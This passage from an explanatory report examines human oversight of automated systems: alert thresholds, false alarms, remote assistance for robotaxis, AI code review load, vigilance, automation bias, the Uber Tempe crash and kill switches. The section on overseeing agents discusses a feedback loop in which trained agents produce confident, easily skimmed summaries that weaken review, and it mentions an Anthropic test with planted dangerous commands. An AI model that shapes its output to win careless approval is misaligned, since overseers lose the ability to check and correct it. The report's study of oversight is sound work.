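No threshold in the table gives both few misses and few false alarms, because some normal sessions lose more than some faulty ones. To reduce both, the desk needs a better measure, such as the loss compared with what the market's movement would explain.

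The choice between two thresholds depends on how much a missed fault costs. Suppose the fault occurs once in 20 trading days and checking an alert costs $10 of staff time. Lowering the threshold from $30,000 to $20,000 raises the chance of catching the fault by 34 percentage points, but it also adds about 430 false alarms over that period, which cost $4,300 to check. The lower threshold is worth using if catching the fault saves more than about $12,600.

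Trading losses include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so a desk should count how often each threshold would have triggered on its own past data and repeat the count when markets change. The calculation assumes that staff check the 400th false alarm as carefully as the first, which is doubtful.

### A million orders and ten faults

False alarms are a much bigger problem when faults are rare. Suppose a firm sends 1,000,000 orders a day, of which 10 are faulty, and its detector catches 99% of faulty orders and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. Each day it will flag about 10 faulty orders and about 1,000 good ones, so only about 1% of its alerts will be real.

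The detector flags 9.9 of the 10 faulty orders on average. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 sound orders, or about 1,000. Staff therefore receive about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about 1% are real. In general, if π is the share of orders that are faulty, *r* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

π*r* ÷ (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

At three minutes each, 1,010 alerts take about 50 hours a day, or more than six full eight-hour shifts.

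A perfect hit rate would catch only one more fault every ten days and would leave the workload unchanged. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the workload to 110 alerts and five and a half hours of work, and 9% of the alerts would be real. When faults are this rare, reducing false alarms usually helps the people watching more than catching the last few faults does.

Six shifts' worth of work also needs more than six people, because the alerts arrive during the six and a half hours the market is open. To handle them in that time, the firm needs 7.8 people working without a pause. With eight people, the average wait before anyone looks at an alert is about 12 minutes, according to a standard queueing formula that assumes alerts arrive at random and some take longer to check than others. With ten people, it is about 30 seconds. The firm would pay two more salaries, and the ten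 people would be idle for more than a fifth of the day, but that idle time keeps the queue short. At the earlier example's loss of $200,000 a minute, a 12-minute wait would cost $2.4 million before anyone had read the alert.

### Ranking, grouping and filtering

Few firms would pay ten people to spend their time dismissing false alarms. Firms can reduce this work by ranking alerts, grouping them or adding a second automatic check. The table shows the results of applying each method separately to the 1,010 alerts, using invented figures for how well each method works.

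| Method | Items for staff | Real faults among them | Hours at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 9.9 | 50 |
| Check only the 200 largest orders | 200 | 2 to 9.9 | 10 |
| Group related alerts | 150 groups | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| Add a second filter | 109 | 8.9 | 5.4 |

Ranking alerts by order value puts the most expensive single mistakes first. If faulty orders tend to be large, the top 200 alerts may include nearly all of them, but if faults are unrelated to size, the top 200 include only about two faulty orders. Ranking by value also hides faults that consist of many small orders. If an algorithm fails to track how much it has sold and keeps placing $5,000 sell orders, those orders might never reach the top of the list, so the firm should also rank by each algorithm's running total.

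Grouping combines alerts that involve the same trader, algorithm or share. It would have suited Citigroup, where 284 alerts from one trader's basket could have appeared as a single item worth US$189 billion. But one click dismisses the whole group. If 40 alerts come from a busy market and the 41st from a real fault in the same share, staff may never see the 41st. Grouping also saves less time than shown in the table if staff open each group to check the alerts inside.

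The second filter in the table passes on 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. This cuts the work by almost nine-tenths, but about one more fault a day is missed. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a similar way to screen AI agents' work before a language model reviews it, gives a test of whether screening saves money. The cost of screening one item must be less than the cost of a review multiplied by the share of reviews avoided. If a review costs $10 and the filter avoids 89% of them, screening saves money if it costs less than $8.90 an item.

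That test ignores the cost of missed faults. *Jev-LiteMAS* identifies wrongly released items as the main risk, because no later step in the review process checks them. Citigroup's independent team had this problem when its system filtered out about 97% of the alerts from the faulty basket. A firm can keep some check on its filter by sending staff a random sample of the alerts it removes. If the filter suppressed roughly 900 alerts each day, a 2% sample would be 18 alerts, or just under an hour's work. With only one real fault among each day's 900, the sample would catch one about every 50 days, so estimating the filter's miss rate would take months. A sudden failure that suppressed many real alerts would show up sooner.

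### What false alarms do to the response

People who receive many false alarms tend to answer fewer of them. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the volunteers answered a share of the alarms roughly equal to the share that were real. Most of the rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

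If traders behaved the same way when only 1% of alerts were real, they would ignore almost every alert. The experiment did not test alarms that unreliable, and a trader can often look at the order before deciding. Still, someone who seriously examined only half the alerts would find about five of the day's ten faults, even though the detector flags 99% of them.

False alarms can also make people trust a system less when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students track a moving target while monitoring gauges with the help of an automatic warning. Some had a warning that often sounded for no reason, and others had one that often missed faults. False alarms harmed overall performance more than misses did. They made participants respond less well to warnings and rely on the system less when it was quiet, whereas misses seemed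 to reduce only that reliance. Counting only the three minutes wasted on a false alarm may therefore understate its harm.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five hospital intensive care units over 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They also reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 89% of them false.

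Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to measure how quickly they responded to patient alarms. In intensive care, 87% of the alarms needed no action, as did 99% of those on an ordinary ward. The more such alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. A busy shift could explain part of this, since it produces more alarms and leaves less time to answer them. Nurses may also have known which patients were in no danger.

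Air traffic control is a partial exception. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) examined about 500 warnings of possible collisions at five US control centres. Nearly half the warnings were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to real ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often begun to separate the aircraft before the warning sounded. Controllers watch the traffic themselves and can quickly see whether a warning makes sense. A person who knows the market only through alerts can't check them this way, and would probably respond more like the laboratory volunteers.

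### How many systems one person can watch

Researchers who study teams of robots have a formula for how many a person can supervise. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) calls this number fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. Then

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

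If a trading algorithm can run for 20 minutes between checks and each check takes two minutes, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11. While the first algorithm runs unattended, the trader has time to check ten others before returning to it.

This is an upper limit because it holds only if the trader is busy every minute and the algorithms need attention one after another. If requests arrive irregularly, a queue forms and the trader has no spare time to clear it. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting times to the formula for people who control several drones, including the time a drone waits in the queue and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Both reduce the number of drones one person can handle.

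The formula does not work when faults are simultaneous. If a price feed fails and all 11 algorithms need attention at once, the trader starts on the last one after 20 minutes, and the average wait is ten. If each algorithm loses $10,000 a minute until the trader reaches it, the firm loses $1.1 million from the waiting alone. Such faults are common enough to plan for, because trading algorithms share price feeds, software and exchanges, and often react to the same news. A firm therefore needs to plan staffing for its worst plausible hour as well as an average one, and to let the trader pause a whole group of algorithms with one command.

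AI agents often seem to have short neglect times. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that takes ten steps in a minute and then needs a two-minute check has a fan-out of 1.5, so one person cannot keep two of them fully occupied.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

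Driverless taxis are the clearest large-scale case of a few people supporting many machines. Waymo (2026), the largest US operator, reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time on 17 February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 cars. The number of cars on the road per agent is lower, because some of the fleet is always charging, parked or under repair.

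Waymo's fleet provided more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week. With seventy people on duty at all times, staff worked 11,760 hours a week, or at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, including idle time.

Each agent can cover 43 cars because agents respond to requests instead of watching every car. A car requests information when its software is unsure, and the software can accept or reject the advice, according to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. The agents do not steer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents may move a stopped vehicle. This arrangement depends on the software detecting when it needs help, because a car that misreads a road with high confidence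 sends no request.

Futurism reported that Waymo had not disclosed how often its cars request help, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 70 people are enough. For example, if each request took 30 seconds and agents were busy half the time, they could handle about one request per car every 43 minutes.

Cruise, General Motors' since-closed robotaxi business, is an example of how much spare capacity an operator might want. In 2023 it said that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At that rate of assistance, the formula requires only one assistant for every 25 to 50 cars, so in the middle of those ranges Cruise had about twice the minimum.

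Waymo said that a spike in requests from its cars created a backlog during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, and that delayed answers added to the congestion. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. According to the company, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. In the example above, if all 43 cars assigned to one agent sent requests at the same moment, the last would wait 21 minutes. More staff would have helped, as would a rule that let the cars proceed without confirmation when the lights were out across a whole district.

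In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their remote staff intervene, what qualifications they have and how long signals take to travel between car and operator. Markey's office (2026) found that safety practices varied widely and that the companies disclosed little about them, and it argues that driverless cars need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a safety driver. Waymo was the only company to use staff overseas, with about half its agents in the Philippines, and Markey asked the US road safety regulator to investigate the industry (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). No rule appears to set a minimum number of staff per car, and a single ratio would suit few fleets because the right number depends on how often the cars need help and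 how long each response takes.

### When the output grows faster than the reviewers

A firm that has enough people monitoring its machines can fall behind as the machines produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

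Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

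For every 100 pull requests the team produced before the growth, it later produced 310. The number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to 99. Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. At that pace, the company would have needed about twice as many reviewers to keep the share of pull requests with comments at 39%.

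The reduced review had no obvious effect on quality. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain. They studied one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools and was unusually enthusiastic about them. The figures are good evidence that review can decline without anyone deciding it should, but weak evidence about the harm this does. A trading firm that doubles its number of algorithms should expect the same pressure on its monitoring desk, and can decide beforehand which alerts it will stop checking.

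### The price of a more reliable result

How much review an AI system needs depends on how well it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, so that people can concentrate on those. A more accurate system does not necessarily need less review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 16 AI systems, using 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers.

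Each system gave an answer and a percentage for its confidence. The researchers set a confidence threshold, accepted answers above it and assumed that a person would review the rest. If *c* is the share of answers accepted, *a* the accuracy of those answers and *h* the share of reviewed cases that people get right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach 76% reliability, people would have had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's low confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did.

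Those shares look large for a gain of three or four percentage points because the researchers were statistically cautious. They chose each threshold on half the cases, aiming for 81% to leave a margin, and tested it on the other half. The system passed only if the lower end of the estimate's uncertainty range was at least 76%. Reviewers picking answers at random would have had to check nearly half of them to reach 81% with either system, so using the confidence figures saved some work with GPT-5.4 and much more with Sonnet 5.

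Over 1,000 cases, moving from about 73% to 81% correct adds some 82 correct results for GPT-5.4 and 85 for Sonnet 5. This takes 392 reviews for GPT-5.4 and 296 for Sonnet 5, or 4.8 and 3.5 reviews per extra correct result. At ten minutes a review, a clinician spends 48 minutes per extra correct result with GPT-5.4 and 35 minutes with Sonnet 5.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, but nobody reviewed the answers, and much of their result depends on this assumption. Reviewers might do worse, since cases that are hard for software may also be hard for people. If they got 80% right, the same thresholds would give about three percentage points less reliability with Sonnet 5 and four less with GPT-5.4. A target of 76% still allows almost one wrong answer in four, and even with reviewers who are right 90% of the time, more review cannot raise the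 reliability of the whole arrangement above 90%. A firm that needs 99% therefore has to improve its reviewers or its software before it hires more people.

A system's stated confidence can also be too coarse for setting a review threshold. One of the 16 systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave only five confidence values across all its answers, so the researchers had only a few levels of review to choose from. A trading desk would have the same problem with a risk score that came only as low, medium or high.

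The agent's record may be a better signal of error than its confidence. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In most of those cases, no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error, typically because the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. A language model classified the runs without a human check. The sample also contained no successful runs, so the study cannot show how many false alarms a search for contradictions would raise. If there were few enough, an alert could show the reviewer the agent's claim beside the evidence against it, which is quicker to judge than a confidence score of 62%.

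## Keeping the people who watch attentive and skilled

People monitoring an automated system can miss a fault even when there are enough staff and the screen is clear. Their attention can fade within an hour. They stop expecting faults if they rarely see a real one, and they tend to stop checking a machine that is reliable. Over months, they may also lose the skill they need to judge its work.

### How attention fades

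In the Second World War, thoroughly trained British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test (1948), people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps. Twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps instead of one, and they had to report each jump. They caught about 84% of the jumps in the first half hour, 74% in the second and 72% in the last.

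Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, many later experiments confirmed it. The decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

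Researchers still disagree about what changes during a watch. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background (lower sensitivity), or they may want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Signal detection theory separates the two. If *r* is the hit rate, *f* the false alarm rate, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, then

sensitivity = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*f*), and criterion = −½ (*z*(*r*) + *z*(*f*)).

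Suppose a watcher's hit rate falls from 84% to 72%. If their false alarm rate also falls, from 2.2% to 0.8%, their sensitivity (the ability to tell real problems from normal activity) stays at 3.0, and they have only become stricter about what they report. If the false alarm rate stays at 2.2%, sensitivity falls to 2.6. A firm can make a strict watcher readier to report, though this will also produce more false alarms. A watcher whose sensitivity has fallen needs a rest or a clearer display.

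In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a substantial average loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many modern tests are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. If people then become less willing to report a signal, they detect fewer signals, but their false alarm rate has almost no room to fall, so the change looks like lost sensitivity. A later analysis designed to avoid this problem still found a loss of sensitivity, along with less willingness to report a signal and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. But when other researchers applied the method to a larger data set, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out lost sensitivity, and expect several causes to operate at once.

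Peter Hancock's *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) attributes part of the decline in vigilance over time to the dull tasks that experimenters impose on people. This is a fair criticism of laboratory studies, but an employer who asks someone to watch a quiet screen all afternoon imposes much the same task.

The design of the display can affect how well people keep watch. Raja Parasuraman's experiments and review in the 1970s linked lost sensitivity to tasks in which events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. Watching a fast list of orders while remembering what is normal for each share is such a task. Showing the normal figure next to the current one removes the need to remember it. According to the National Academies' review, people generally detect sounds more reliably than visual signals and miss brief signals more often, so an alert should make a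 noise and stay on the screen.

### Faults too rare to expect

People miss rare things even when they are not tired. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists later studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

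The evidence points clearly to a stricter criterion, meaning that people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards "nothing there", with no reliable change in sensitivity, their ability to tell whether a target was present. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had usable data.

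Becoming stricter when faults are rare is partly reasonable, since most things that look odd are then harmless. But the right criterion also depends on what each mistake costs. If π is the share of orders that are faulty, a person should report an order once the evidence is more than

((1 − π) ÷ π) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a faulty order as from a sound one. If one order in 100,000 is faulty, a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $1 million, the threshold is almost exactly 1. The person should report orders as readily as if half of them were faulty and both mistakes cost the same. Someone who adjusts only to the rarity of faults will be far too strict.

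The shift was larger when experimenters told people after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies exaggerate the effect for jobs where people get little immediate feedback. A trader who opens an alert often learns within minutes that it was harmless, so the laboratory results may apply better to trading desks than to radiology departments.

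Extremely rare targets are even harder to find. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of searches from a phone game about airport screening. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They were playing for fun, so the exact figures may not carry over to paid work. For staff who see only alerts, the relevant rate is the share of alerts that are real, so cutting false alarms should also make them more willing to believe an alert.

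Some of these misses may be response errors, where people see the target but press the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), argued that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of their mistakes. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) reported that people searching more realistic baggage images still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. An undo button is easy to add and worth having, but it doesn't help someone who never saw the fault.

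### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is a different problem, because even an alert person may not check the machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task that included monitoring gauges. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. The computer was usually right, but only the gauges were always right.

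Students who relied on a computer noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without a computer noticed 97% of them. Students followed the computer's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them.

They may still have been better off with the computer. Suppose it catches a share *h* of all events, people act on every correct prompt, and they notice 59% of the rest. Together they catch *h* + 0.59(1 − *h*), which exceeds the 97% caught without the computer when *h* is above about 93%. An aid that catches 99% of faults is therefore worth having even if it makes people careless about the other 1%, unless those faults do much more damage than the rest.

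Professionals also make mistakes when they rely on automation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested experienced airline pilots in a simulator. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, though other indicators showed nothing wrong. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They attribute the bias to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks give less attention to those that seem to run well without them. Each uneventful hour makes this seem sensible, so practice with a reliable machine can strengthen the habit.

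Some kinds of training help a little. In a study by Skitka and colleagues (2000), teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the computer had failed to report. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of 24 participants experience the machine's failures during training, and those people checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. Firms should therefore show monitors the system's errors during training.

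### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it hit her.

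| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Kept changing its classification among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was likely and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its design did not account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, and expected the operator to deal with real emergencies.

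The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She took the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg and braked just after. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

At 44 miles an hour, the car travelled more than 100 metres between first detecting Herzberg and hitting her. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed about 57 metres to stop. An alert at first detection would have left enough room, but such early alerts would also have sounded for many harmless objects. The actual alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to react. The operator's attention to the road was therefore the only safeguard that could have worked in time, and Uber had done little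 to maintain it.

Uber banned phones and had a camera facing the operator, but its managers rarely checked the recordings. It originally put two people in each car but removed the second in late 2017. It also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber later restored the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This fits Elish's account of the nearest human taking the blame.

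### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people who only monitor would lose the skills they need to take over. The best-known recent measurement comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera), and the doctors used it on some days and not on others.

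Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational, and critics offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, noted that the centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so tired or hurried doctors may have found less. The detection rate in examinations with AI was about 25%, also lower than before. Lost skill cannot easily explain that drop, unless the doctors had become so passive that they did worse even with its help. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain both falls.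 The study does not settle whether AI caused the decline, but it is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly.

Skills also fade unevenly. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. A trader who supervises algorithms would probably still remember how to cancel an order but be slower to notice that a position makes no sense.

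Beginners may never acquire the skill to supervise automated work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The test came straight after a short session, so it is weak evidence about the effects of months of use. But a firm that gives all its routine work to machines should consider how its future supervisors will learn to recognise good work.

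### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because using AI agents for long periods weakens the judgement, attention and expertise that people need to supervise the agents.

Training may make inattentive supervision worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and treat a user's approval as a sign of success. An alert supervisor might reject a poor plan that a tired one approves because the summary reads well. If training rewards that approval, later versions may produce more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim, and supervisors will then examine them even less.

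The evidence for these claims varies widely. The table includes Anthropic's test with planted commands, described earlier, although it is not part of their argument.

| Claim | Evidence from people who use agents | Evidence by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| People stop examining requests | Anthropic's test, in which people refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Experiments on alarms and automation bias |
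| People lose track of what the system is doing | Studies of how developers work with programming agents, and users' own accounts | Experiments with older automation |
| Skill fades over months | Users' own accounts | Colonoscopy, and studies of people writing or learning with AI |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | None | Studies in which people preferred chatbots that flattered them |

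Only the first claim has much experimental support from agents. As evidence of lasting effects on the mind, Mitchell and colleagues cite Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used a chatbot showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. This was a small preprint about essay writing, and weaker connectivity during an easier task does not show that anyone lost an ability.

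Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise and follow as they happen. The difference is real, but Anthropic's usage data partly support the objection, because experienced users of its programming agent interrupt it more often than beginners do. The feedback loop may also weaken if developers rely more on AI feedback and less on human approval, though that would remove people from another check.

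A convincing test would follow two groups for several months, one supervising agents and the other doing the same work itself, and measure how well each group finds faults at the start and the end. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to assume that attention to approval requests will fall during a session, and to treat lasting loss of skill as a risk worth measuring.

### Shifts, practice and cameras

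Short monitoring turns have the clearest support. In Mackworth's test, people caught 84% of signals in the first half hour and an average of about 76% over two hours. If monitors at a trading desk declined at the same rate, changing them every half hour would cut misses by about a third. A market that opens for six and a half hours would need 13 turns, which two people could share if they had other useful work in between. Twelve two-minute handovers would take 48 minutes of their combined time. Handovers also add risk. Citigroup's faulty order went out eight minutes after one desk had passed its monitoring to another. Shorter breaks may be enough, since one early experiment found that 30 seconds off in every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance.

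Giving the watcher more to do can help, but only up to a point. The National Academies' review describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance. They still missed signals throughout, and other studies found that performance declined again when the mental work was too great. The kind of task matters too. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses, though the workshops did not measure whether this helped them catch more errors.

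Having monitors briefly do the machine's job themselves is more promising. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display while they flew a simulator. After 40 minutes with the automation, they were detecting few of its failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures once the automation resumed. On a trading desk, a monitor could spend ten minutes a day working out from client orders what the bank's position should be, then compare it with the system's figure. This would take each person less than an hour a week and give them practice at the check that finally revealed Citigroup's error.

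Firms can also ask people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that this and similar prompts made people less likely to accept wrong AI advice, but people liked the most effective designs least. A firm should expect complaints and should probably reserve such prompts for decisions that justify the extra time.

The rarity effect has proved hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback improved detection (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*). These bursts also increased false alarms, as expected with a looser criterion. For a desk where a miss costs 100,000 times as much as a false alarm, the better detection is worth the extra false alarms. Paying people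 more for finding rare targets than common ones also helped in the experiments reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, but a firm that paid a bonus for each fault found would need to make sure that nobody created faults to collect it.

Software can also monitor the people who watch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that employers may use such data to judge staff, and that any measure becomes less reliable once people know about it. Someone who knows that the firm times each review can wait before clicking. A camera is harder to fool, and would have caught the Uber operator's repeated glances at her phone if anyone had been checking. But attention also fades when people only have to listen for a signal, so a camera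 can't show whether someone facing the screen is taking anything in.

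## Stopping the system and taking over

Someone who notices a fault still has to stop the system and deal with the situation it leaves. A trading firm that halts an algorithm still owns the shares the algorithm bought, and a driver who takes over from an automated driving system has to steer the car.

### What a kill switch leaves behind

Suppose a faulty algorithm has bought $30 million of shares by mistake and has orders for another $10 million waiting at the exchange. A kill switch cancels the waiting orders, except any that trade before the cancellation arrives, but the firm still owns the $30 million of shares. Selling them at once would probably push the price down, while selling them slowly leaves the firm exposed to price changes for longer.

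Cancelling orders also doesn't stop a running algorithm from sending more, so the switch must block new orders as well, or staff must disconnect the algorithm from the market. This matters most when orders trade almost as soon as they arrive, because hardly any are left to cancel.

Some firms need to keep trading to control their risk. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share all day and earns the small difference between the two prices. It often hedges the shares it accumulates, for example by selling index futures. Suppose it has bought $20 million of shares, and someone stops its software after it has sold only $15 million of futures. The remaining $5 million is unprotected, and a 2% fall in the market would cost the firm $100,000. Other traders may also suffer when market makers stop trading. On 6 May 2010, after many such firms had withdrawn, some shares traded at one cent.

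### How much to stop, and how fast

A firm can build its kill switch to stop one algorithm, all its trading on one market, or everything.

| What stops | What staff must know first | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **One algorithm** | Which algorithm is at fault | Positions that this algorithm was hedging |
| **One market** | That the trouble is confined to that market | Positions there that the firm hedges elsewhere, or the reverse |
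| **The whole firm** | Only that something is badly wrong | Every unfinished client order and hedge |

A narrow stop does less damage but requires more diagnosis. One solution is to first stop the algorithm most likely to be at fault, then stop all of the firm's trading if the position is still growing 30 seconds later. The firm has to write that rule beforehand, because few people would choose to shut down their employer's business with so little time to think.

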